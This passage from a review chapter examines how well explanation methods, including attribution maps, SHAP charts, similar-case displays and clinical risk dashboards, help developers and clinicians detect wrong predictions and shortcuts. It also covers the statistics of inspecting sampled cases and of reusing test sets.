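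Hinns and Martens tested the tables on networks that distinguish horses from zebras. They added watermarks to different shares of the zebra images in the training data, then calculated attributions on test images that all had watermarks. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the training zebras had one, while accuracy remained fairly stable until the share rose above 25%.

Clark and colleagues (see the previous section) found that attribution maps may highlight a watermark whether or not it predicts the class. Hinns and Martens partly avoided this problem by using the same test images for every network, so the watermark's appearance can't explain why its rank rose from one network to the next. But they did not train a network on images where watermarks were equally common on horses and zebras, so the rank could partly reflect how often the network had seen watermarks.

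The method also finds only parts that the segmentation model can identify. In this experiment, the researchers themselves added "watermark" to the list of parts. A developer who doesn't suspect a watermark might leave it off, and the table would then omit its influence.

For data in tables, *XALIGN*, by Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), averages attributions over ranges of a feature's values, such as loans of similar length. It averages TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME attributions separately and shows the results as colours. It also extracts rules from a random forest by following each path through its decision trees. Squares on top of the colours show how many of the rules leading to the selected class use each range.

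The researchers applied it to a standard dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. All three methods and the rules linked savings of under 100 Deutschmarks to bad credit risk. For other instalment plans, the three methods agreed but the rules gave the opposite result, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution about this feature.

We may learn little about the model from a contradiction of this kind, because the number of rules doesn't measure the size of an effect. A condition near the top of a tree may affect hundreds of applicants and one near the bottom only three, but each rule counts once. In a second study, on weather data, the lowest height of a cloud event appeared in many rules for all three classes, although its average attributions were small. Agreement between the attribution methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, since TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate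 Shapley values. An average can hide opposite effects. If a long loan raises the predicted risk for half of the applicants in a range and lowers it equally for the other half, the average attribution is zero.

Three specialists tried XALIGN in single interviews, without another tool for comparison. All agreed that they could identify the features driving the predictions and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed that they understood why the model had made a prediction, and the other two were unsure. The meteorologist, who had the least experience with explanation methods, found it hardest to relate the rules to the attributions.

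## Explanations shown to clinicians one patient at a time

At the bedside, the true label is still unknown, so a display can't mark errors. At most, it can give the clinician reasons to suspect that a prediction is wrong.

Medical knowledge can give doctors reason to doubt a prediction. *A Visual Analytics System for Multi-model Comparison on Clinical Data Predictions* (Li, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2020) cites the case of a neural network that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Doctors had treated these patients aggressively in intensive care, so most of them survived, and the network learned to associate asthma with lower risk. An explanation that listed asthma as lowering the risk would alert most doctors, whether or not the patient survived. Few errors are this obvious, and designers have tried several ways to expose the others.

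### Editing a patient's history

*RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) uses six months of medical visits to predict whether a patient will soon develop heart failure. Its neural network calculates how much each diagnosis, treatment and prescription contributes to the risk score. In the view for a single patient, visits run from left to right, and each item's height shows its contribution. A line shows the score at each visit, calculated from the record up to that point. A doctor can see whether a high score comes from an old diagnosis or a recent prescription.

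An editor lets users add or delete items, move visits to other dates and rerun the model. Users can also ask for certain items to count more, which retrains part of the network on that patient.

In the main example, a fictional analyst looks at patients who developed heart failure and picks the one with the lowest score, 0.076. The patient's record lists high blood pressure and aspirin, but also serious injuries and painkillers. She deletes the injuries and the related drugs, moves the visits closer together and requests more weight for four items, including high blood pressure. The score rises to 0.600, and she suspects that the injuries had distorted the model's prediction.

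The example doesn't establish this, because she made several changes at once, and one of them trained the network to give a higher score. She also knew the outcome, while a clinician who saw a score of 0.076 would have had no reason to start editing. The same steps might also raise the score of a patient who stays healthy. Deleting only the injuries and rerunning the original network would have been a fairer test.

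Without a correction, even the original scores would overstate a patient's risk. The researchers matched each patient who developed heart failure with ten who didn't, so the condition was much more common in the training data than among ordinary patients.

Two medical experts warned that the contributions could burden doctors, who would have to check them all. They preferred a simple display that picked out a few points worth discussing and explained them on request. Kwon and colleagues did not run a user study.

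### Waterfall charts

A waterfall chart starts at the model's average prediction. Each bar moves up or down by one feature's SHAP value, and the last bar ends at the patient's score. Fan, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning enables early identification of financial risk and resource optimization*, use one for a model trained on colorectal cancer operations to predict whether a patient's treatment will cost more than 99,900 yuan, the benchmark for fixed hospital payments. For one patient, the chart rises from 0.388 to 0.96, mainly because of complications after surgery, a laparoscopy-assisted operation and a long hospital stay.

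The chart clearly shows where the score comes from. But complications and length of stay are unknown before the operation, so an estimate made then must use assumed values for both. Without these two features, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.815.

Clinicians tried an online version with 12 patients. Four had initial risks of 64% to 90%. After changes to their treatment, the estimates fell to between 17% and 44%, and all four patients stayed within the benchmark. One patient's estimate fell from 75% to 17% after doctors brought the patient's blood sugar under control. Blood sugar is not among the features the paper lists, so some other input must have changed, perhaps the choice of open surgery, which the model associates with lower costs.

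Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether changing treatment reduced costs or the first estimates were too high. A SHAP value describes the model's calculation and doesn't predict the effect of changing treatment. Fan and colleagues warn against choosing an operation on financial grounds.

### Comparing several models

A clinician might also become suspicious if several models disagreed about a patient. Li and colleagues built a system that compares models' feature contributions across many patients, but it doesn't flag individual patients on whom the predictions differ. They trained six tree-based models on 12,886 records of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, to predict death in hospital. Five had AUCs between 0.89 and 0.91. Most of the models still formed separate clusters on a map of the feature contributions, so models that perform about equally well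 can weigh the same patient's features differently.

The system also measures how consistently a feature's contribution follows from its value. For length of stay, a LightGBM model was more consistent than a decision tree and a random forest, and Li and colleagues infer that clinicians can rely more on this feature when they use LightGBM. That inference is doubtful because they calculated SHAP values for LightGBM but used a different method for the other two models, which could explain the gap. Contributions may also vary for good reasons, for example if a long stay is a worse sign in older patients.

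Agreement between models is only weak evidence that they are right, because models trained on the same records can make the same mistake. For example, all six models might well have wrongly learned that asthma protects pneumonia patients.

### Explaining a heartbeat by similar heartbeats

Doctors often reason from earlier patients, so an explanation that shows similar cases may suit them better than a list of contributions. Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, designed such an explanation for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Their neural network sorts single heartbeats into four classes: normal, supraventricular ectopic (an extra beat that starts above the lower chambers), ventricular ectopic (one that starts in the lower chambers) and fusion (a mixture of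 a normal and a ventricular beat). Its accuracy on held-out beats was 98.3% overall, but only about 70% for supraventricular and fusion beats, which are rare.

The software finds similar beats in three steps:

1. It runs every training beat through the network and stores the 32 numbers that the last hidden layer produces.
2. It does the same for the new beat and finds the 50 training beats with the closest numbers.
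3. It predicts the most common label among these 50 neighbours.

The neighbours therefore determine the displayed prediction, and the explanation doesn't have to approximate another calculation. But which beats count as similar still depends on the network.

A bar chart shows how many neighbours have each label. A row of dots shows the neighbours in order of similarity, and selecting some of them overlays their waveforms. If 40 neighbours are normal and ten are fusion beats, the prediction "normal" is less reliable when those ten are the closest neighbours than when they are the most distant. Waveforms that nearly coincide suggest that the training data contain many beats like this one. If the waveforms differ widely, such beats may be rare, or the network may have learned the wrong features.

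The neighbours can also show why a prediction is uncertain. In one example, 30 neighbours were supraventricular and 20 were normal, and many of the normal ones had a higher T wave, a bump in the trace. A clinician can then judge which group the patient's T wave resembles, a comparison that a score of 0.6 alone would not suggest.

The label counts can mislead when one class dominates. About 89% of the beats in the data are normal, so a network that couldn't tell beats apart at all would find about 45 normal neighbours out of 50 for every beat. Suresh and colleagues give that same count as an example of a fairly certain prediction, but it is reassuring only if the network separates the classes well.

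Labels can also conflict because of how people assigned them. The doctors who labelled each beat also saw the beats before and after it, whereas the network receives each beat alone. Some nearly identical beats therefore have different labels, which led study participants to ask how the beats were labelled.

An editor designed with a cardiologist's advice lets users stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of a beat and see how its neighbours change. If a slight change reverses the prediction, the clinician has reason to distrust it.

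The editor can also create false confidence. One participant thought that the model had called a beat ventricular because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching the beat would make the model call it normal. It did, and the participant became more confident that the beat was ventricular. But ventricular ectopic beats typically have a broad spike, as another participant noted, so the test confirmed how the model behaved without showing that its behaviour made medical sense.

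### Did the neighbours help clinicians resist wrong predictions?

Eleven physicians and three medical students used the display of neighbours, with and without the editor, and a comparison display. The comparison display showed the predicted class and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the beat that LIME rated as important. With each display, participants judged 12 beats, four of which the model had misclassified. The table shows how often they agreed with the model.

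| Display | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted regions | 64% | 73% |
| Similar beats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar beats and editor | 67% | 50% |

When shown the highlights, participants agreed with wrong predictions at least as often as with correct ones. Seven first leaned towards the right class and then found reasons to accept the model's wrong answer. When shown the neighbours, participants more often withheld judgement and asked for more information. One participant rejected a wrong prediction of "normal" because the normal neighbours had a P wave, a small bump before the main spike, and the patient's beat didn't.

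The difference of 25 percentage points is encouraging. Suresh and colleagues don't report a significance test, but a rough calculation from their standard deviations gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 44 points. No participant saw the prediction without an explanation, so the highlights may have made people too ready to trust it, and the neighbours may have helped less than it appears from the table. Participants who withheld agreement also wouldn't necessarily have made the right diagnosis. The editor, which participants always used last, brought no measurable improvement.

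### A risk trajectory with linked factors

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes AICare, a tool in use at the hospitals that took part in the study. It estimates the risk of death within a year for dialysis patients and the risk of preterm birth for women expecting more than one baby. Clinicians had told the designers that a single score lacked context, so AICare plots the risk over all the patient's visits. A list next to the plot ranks factors by importance. A doctor can select one, such as the blood protein albumin, to add its history to the plot and check whether it changed when the risk did. A language model summarises the findings, and another view compares the patient with others.

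Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and trainees, each assessed five patients with AICare and five without it, using the same kind of record. Nine used AICare first and seven used it second.

Participants gave an average rating of 80 out of 100 for usefulness, and they rated the risk plot higher than any other feature. Ratings for ease of use were lower, at 64, and several participants found the plot cluttered when it showed many factors. The table gives the comparisons with unaided work.

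| Measure | Clinicians | Without AICare | With AICare | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Seconds per patient | 12 | 113 | 118 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |

The clinicians found the work easier with AICare, but not faster. Three junior clinicians took about a third less time and nine senior ones took slightly longer, but neither change was statistically significant.

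The accuracy figures come from eight clinicians at one hospital, who made 40 assessments in each condition. They got 25 right without AICare and 29 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among the five senior clinicians and fell from 73% to 60% among the three junior ones. These groups are too small to show that AICare helps senior clinicians and harms junior ones, but the possibility is worth testing in a larger study.

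The model alone was right about eight of the ten patients, so a clinician who saw five of them with AICare would have seen one wrong prediction on average. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included wrong predictions to see how people would respond, but they don't report how many the clinicians caught. Clinicians' confidence rose without a clear gain in accuracy, which would be harmful if it also rose when the model was wrong.

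In screen recordings, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk plot and switched between past and current data more often than junior clinicians did. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as active testing of the model's reasoning. They may be right, but frequent checking doesn't show that clinicians find the model's errors.

Clinicians caught some faulty reasons. A chief physician noticed that the language model had cited a digestive disease as a risk, although the record showed that the patient didn't have one. The physician could find this mistake by checking the text against the record, but would have had to wait for the outcome to find out whether the risk estimate was wrong.

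### Can an explanation justify a decision?

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient, and that thorough validation of the model is a better basis for relying on it. Part of the difficulty is that explaining a prediction doesn't show that it is right. *Data over dialogue* (2025) criticises research on explainable medical AI for neglecting justification.

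Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) raise another objection, about fidelity, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They question whether explanations produced after the fact deliver the benefits people expect. According to *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, HealthExec's news report on the article, they call the result "ersatz understanding" because users wrongly believe they understand the model better.

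One response is to build models that don't need a separate explanation. *A machine learning framework for interpretable predictions in patient pathways* (Zilker, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2024) restricts how features can interact in a neural network, so that users can inspect each feature's effect directly. The model predicts which patients with signs of sepsis will need intensive care, and its AUC was slightly higher than that of XGBoost, a widely used method that is harder to interpret. This answers the objection about fidelity, since no separate explanation has to approximate the model, but not the objection about justification, because a transparent model can still be wrong about a patient. Zilker and colleagues interviewed clinicians about the display but did not report an experiment on clinicians' decisions.

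*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations may not reproduce a model's actual reasoning. It argues that they can still help users understand how a model behaves, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify decisions that draw on AI.

An explanation alone can't show that a prediction is correct, as the critics say, but a clinician can combine it with medical knowledge, as in the case of asthma and pneumonia. An absurd reason is good evidence that something is wrong, but a plausible reason is only weak evidence that the prediction is right, because wrong predictions often have plausible reasons too. It takes experiments to find out whether clinicians actually notice absurd reasons.

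### Experiments with biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations highlighted parts of medical images.

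Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and its explanations than without AI, a gain that combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations. With deliberately biased models, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not make up for the loss.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a highlighted bone shows only which area the model used, so the clinician still has to work out that the model may be using bone density as a sign of age, and that age is distorting the diagnosis. Participants in the heartbeat study had a similar problem and asked what in the highlighted section was supposed to matter.

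Showing clinicians similar cases might not have exposed this bias either. If a model has learned to associate old age with pneumonia, the neighbours of an 85-year-old patient may be other old people with pneumonia. Their labels would agree, making the prediction look more reliable than it is. Suresh and colleagues tested ordinary errors, so their results don't show how clinicians would cope with a systematic bias.

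Later evidence also gives little support to highlighted images. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it covers, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of important pixels. The additional gain with the map, about seven more correct readings out of 875, was not statistically significant. Another of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated a different kind of map as understandable and trustworthy, but such ratings don't show that a map improves diagnosis.

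Most of these comparisons don't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes a control for this. In ten cases, clinicians first chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw the AI's recommended dose, and finally saw that dose with an explanation they didn't know was false. The researchers had made the false explanations by shuffling the contributions among the features, and experts had checked that none was medically plausible. If clinicians gain as much confidence from shuffled explanations as from real ones, the content of the explanations can't be the reason.

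## What inspected cases can establish about the whole model

A developer who inspects single cases usually wants to know how the model behaves across all cases, such as how often it makes a certain mistake or what rule it follows, while a clinician judges one patient at a time. How much the developer can learn about the whole model from a few cases depends largely on how they were picked.

### From a few cases to an error rate

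Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a developer opens the 100 errors and finds that 60 are patients over 65. The errors alone don't show that the model does worse on older patients, because patients over 65 may make up just as large a share of the correct predictions.

| Patients | Errors | Correct | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 60 | 540 | 600 | 10% |
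| 65 or under | 40 | 360 | 400 | 10% |

Most of the errors involve patients over 65 only because most of the patients are over 65. A developer who looks only at errors can't discover this. The developer could compare the errors with a random sample of 100 of the 900 correct predictions. About 60 of the sampled patients, give or take ten, would be over 65, which is enough to rule out a large age difference between the two groups.

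The developer may also look for a particular kind of failure and find none. If 63 randomly drawn patients show no such failure, it could still affect almost 5% of all patients. At a true rate of 5%, the chance of missing it 63 times in a row is 0.95⁶³, or about 4%. In general, after n random cases without a failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without the failure. If one of the 63 patients does show the failure, the 95% interval for its rate runs from 0.04% to 8.5%, so the developer knows that the failure exists but has very little idea how common it is.

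The limit applies to the group the cases came from. If the 63 patients are a random sample of the model's errors, the failure may account for up to 5% of the errors. If the overall error rate is 20%, that is only 1% of all patients. Inspecting a sample of errors is therefore an efficient way to look for failures that produce wrong predictions, but it cannot reveal correct predictions that the model made for bad reasons.

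Cases that a user chose to click on can't support a valid estimate for the whole model. In a class-probability plot, people tend to open the boxes that stand out, such as confident errors at the ends of the axis. Finding no failure among 63 of those is almost no evidence about patients near the threshold, and no formula can correct for this because nobody knows how likely each patient was to attract a click. If the software instead draws 20 patients at random from each range of scores, the developer can weight each range by its number of patients and get a valid estimate. A button that opens random cases would be easy to add to most of these tools.

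### When developers reuse the test set

Developers usually change a model after inspecting cases, and then want to know whether it has improved. Suppose the model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 held-out patients, and the developer reads their records and adds exceptions that correct 50 of the errors. Measured accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.85, even if the exceptions never apply to another patient. Few developers would do this, but keeping whichever version does best on the same patients also inflates measured accuracy, to a lesser degree.

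Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why this is hard to correct afterwards. A score on held-out data is a fair estimate only if the model doesn't depend on those data. If a developer chooses 20 versions in advance and tests them all, standard corrections for multiple testing can deal with the problem. These corrections don't apply when the result of one test determines what the developer tries next, which is how people work with a visual tool.

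An earlier paper from the same group, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), cites competitions run by the company Kaggle. Entrants could submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a fixed test set. At the end, Kaggle scored the best entries on previously unused data, which often revealed significant overfitting to the reused test set.

The simplest remedy is to divide the held-out data, inspect one part freely and leave the other untouched until the model is final. The loss of precision is modest. With an accuracy of about 0.80, the margin of error rises from 1.1 percentage points for all 4,784 held-out patients in the admission data to 1.6 points for half of them. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) similarly proposes that scientists form hypotheses on an exploration set and confirm them on a separate one before publication.

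Dwork and colleagues also offer a way to reuse the same held-out data many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the data:

1. The developer submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, for example 0.01 plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training value. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
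3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out value with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The answers to a developer's questions reveal so little about the held-out cases that the developer can't tailor a model to them. The proof relies on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can depend on any single record. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, provided few of the questions expose overfitting.

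But the theorem's constants are so large that answering 100 questions to within five percentage points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence, would require about 55 million held-out cases. Thresholdout may work well with far fewer, but the guarantee wouldn't cover a hospital with a few thousand patients. Thresholdout also doesn't suit visual inspection, because a plot of every held-out case reveals everything the algorithm is designed to withhold. A developer who wants to look at cases still needs a separate set for that.

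### Can people learn a model's rule from explained cases?

Explanations might make large samples unnecessary. If developers can grasp the rule a model follows from a few explained cases, they can work out its output for the rest. Researchers test this by asking people to predict the model's output for new cases.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people artificial curves and asked whether an AI would label each one A or B. Every A curve contained a peak and every B curve a valley, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked the section the AI had supposedly based its decision on. For one group the heatmap lay exactly over the peak or valley, and for the others the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's labels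 for 20 more with the heatmap but no feedback.

| Overlap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%, so heatmaps that were 70% correct helped very little. The effect of lowering the heatmaps' correctness from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

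Only 23 of the 51 participants who saw perfect heatmaps predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly. Of those 23, just 12 could say that the AI looked for peaks and valleys, and nine described a different pattern. Many participants also overestimated their understanding. In the two groups with the worst heatmaps, nobody got more than 15 curves right, but 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

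Baer and colleagues used abstract curves so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and they set the labels themselves instead of training a model. A developer who knows the data might do better than the participants did. Since every group saw heatmaps, the study also can't show whether an inaccurate heatmap is worse than none.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did include people who saw no explanations. They recruited 1,150 participants online and used real neural networks that distinguished three pairs of classes: huskies and wolves, two families of leaves, and two species of fox. Each participant studied 15 images with the network's predictions, in three batches of five. After each batch, they predicted the network's output for seven new images without any explanation. Some participants saw attribution maps from one of six methods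 alongside the images they studied. A control group saw maps of the areas that stand out to the eye, calculated without the network.

The table shows how often participants predicted the network correctly after the third batch.

| Images | No maps | Control maps | Six attribution methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 67.9% to 84.1% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 79.5% to 86.3% |
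| Foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% to 62.6% |

The network for huskies and wolves classified animals by whether the background was snow or grass, and the maps made this fairly easy to notice. Over all three batches, three of the six methods were significantly better than no maps, and Grad-CAM did best. Three methods also helped with the leaves, though by less, and none helped with the foxes.

The fox task is the closest of the three to debugging, because the network had misclassified half of the images that participants saw. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed because they show which regions the network used but not which features within them. Highlighting an ear helps little if the two species differ in the shape of their ears. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Three tasks are too few to settle whether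 this explanation is right, since the tasks also differed in other ways.

Scores from the usual deletion test of fidelity did not predict which methods would help people. Fel (2024) discusses these experiments in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* and concludes that attribution maps are sufficient to identify biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Much of the thesis then deals with methods intended to identify both the concept a network has recognised and its location.

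### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Snow is easy to see in photographs of wolves, but other shortcuts appear in only some images or are hard to see at all. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who wasn't looking for it.

They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they calculated a "spurious score":

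score = P(prediction with the signal added is class j | prediction without it is not class j),

where j is the class that had the signal in training. Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut, and networks with scores below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as sound.

Attribution maps highlighted the tag when the image contained one and the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it for sound networks. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. For the hand X-rays, maps from the four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 when the network relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 when it didn't. For the dogs, maps from the simplest method resembled the ideal map more closely for the sound network (0.76) than for the one with the shortcut (0.71), so a developer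 who relied on them would suspect the wrong network.

A developer who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues argue that the developer would get little warning from such images. Their own numbers are less clear, because on untagged hand X-rays three of the four methods produced maps that were only weakly similar for the two kinds of network (0.35 to 0.39). But in practice a developer has one network and no sound copy to compare it with, so an unusual map wouldn't necessarily look wrong. All the methods worked poorly for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

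They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Sound, warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
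| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has defined with examples. Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the classifier with the shortcut, so Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when people don't know what to look for. This conclusion is a little harsh, because explanations made even unwarned people hesitate about the flawed classifier. Those who saw attribution maps or concept scores rated the sound classifier 4 and the flawed one 3, while those without explanations rated both 4. That hesitation could be useful if it led people to run further tests, but a neutral rating wouldn't keep a flawed model out of use.

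Researchers still disagree about how general this result is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works for all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some types may be effective after all. The experiment with huskies and wolves also suggests that the result doesn't always hold, since participants noticed the snow without being told about it. The difference may be that every photograph has a background, so people kept seeing the shortcut highlighted.

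### Data scientists and planted faults

Lay participants who see a few images are a poor substitute for data scientists who can explore the data freely. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and one of two explanation tools. The data came from a US census and recorded whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. One tool showed SHAP values. The other showed a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so it can be plotted directly.

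The researchers had planted several faults, such as changing the age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike, even though any expression of doubt counted. One participant noticed that three categories all meant a federal employee. On average, participants identified about two and a half of six issues, but they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some used the charts to explain away what they saw. One noted the spike at 38, admitted not knowing the reason and concluded that it "makes sense".

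The participants were more careful with single cases. When the researchers asked them to suggest improvements to the model from explanations of its predictions for 20 people it had misclassified, eight of the 11 recognised that they couldn't do this effectively.

In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to deploy it. Across groups, about two thirds considered the model ready. Many relied on the accuracy figures or their own experience.

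Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists trust such tools too much. The rearranged charts support this, because people who examined them closely should have objected. The missed faults are weaker evidence, because no group worked without a tool, and data scientists with only a spreadsheet might have missed even more.

### Correcting a shortcut

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can try to remove it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares removal methods under difficult but realistic conditions, with few images and a shortcut that almost always matches the true label. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

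Most of these methods need group labels, which record each image's class and whether the shortcut is present. Group DRO, for instance, trains the network to minimise the loss on the group where it is highest, and Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer on a small set in which the groups are balanced. Methods that build on explanations generally did better. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which alters images so that the prediction changes and adds the altered images to the training data. Explanations can therefore help correct a model even if people have trouble reading them.

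Finding the groups was harder, because labelling every image by hand is often infeasible. Delzer and Bender therefore also tried Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters the attribution maps of many images, hoping that images with the shortcut would end up together. The method worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the pattern.

The same shortage makes it hard to choose between corrected models. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in 98 of 100 validation images. A network that relies only on the shortcut is then 98% accurate and looks better than a sound network that is 95% accurate. Comparing the networks only on the two exceptions doesn't help much, because accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Collecting or constructing more images that break the pattern would probably help more than another correction method.

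### What visual tools let people do

The software also affects whether an analyst can follow up a suspicion. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) reviews 184 papers from IEEE VIS, the main visualisation conference, published between 2016 and 2025. It records whether each paper described users changing the data, the model or its input.

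| Reported action | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Users acted within the tool | 60.3% |
| Users acted outside it, for example by writing code | 12.5% |
| The paper only envisioned an action | 12.0% |
| None | 15.2% |

The 28 papers in the last row present tools that only explain a model. Someone may later use what they learned from these tools, but the papers don't report it.

Xing and colleagues counted displays of true labels only among the 36 systems in which users assign or correct labels. Nine of these systems showed the true labels, seven of them alongside the predicted ones. Five showed only predicted labels, and 22 showed neither, though a common alternative was to plot the distributions of correct and incorrect predictions. Surprisingly few tools for correcting labels display the labels directly, but these figures can't be extended to the other 148 papers.

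Of the 118 systems for steering model development in the review, 95 visualised results from model evaluation. The most frequent action was adjusting hyperparameters (settings developers choose before training), reported for 39 systems. These counts don't support the review's claim of "unequivocal evidence" for the merits of visual analytics in machine learning, because a reported action isn't necessarily an improvement, and the reports mostly come from the people who built the tools. Developers who choose settings after studying evaluation results are reusing their test data unless they hold back another set, and the review didn't record whether they did.

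### What a single case can prove

These experiments show limits on what people can infer from explained cases, but a single case can still disprove a general claim. For example, a hospital might require that a patient's postcode never affect the prediction. If a developer changes the postcode in one record, reruns the model and gets a different prediction, the model has violated the requirement, however the developer picked the patient. Fidelity isn't a concern either, because the developer ran the model itself, not an approximation.

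Inspecting cases also helps developers decide which groups to measure, since they can calculate a group's error rate only after a person or a search program has identified the group. In the hospital case study, people discovered the patients without recorded medication and the informative diagnosis "Unspecified" because they looked at groups of cases and knew how the department worked. Counts then showed how serious the problems were. The controlled experiment with ModelTracker found no gain in model performance, but finding a fault of this kind can be very valuable even if inspection rarely uncovers one.

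The studies of understanding may also underestimate what experts can do. Most participants saw a fixed set of images or curves and could not test their ideas, whereas a developer can search the data and rerun the model. The data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues could explore the data to check what the chart suggested, but most of them still took the spike at age 38 at face value.

### From one suspicious case to a test

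Patient 2 from the first section went home despite a score of 0.90. Suppose the removal explanation for this patient is a single antibiotic, and the full record shows that the patient received one precautionary dose after a doctor cleaned a wound. The model's features record only that a doctor ordered the drug. The developer suspects that the model treats every order as a sign of serious infection and so scores patients who received only a single dose too high.

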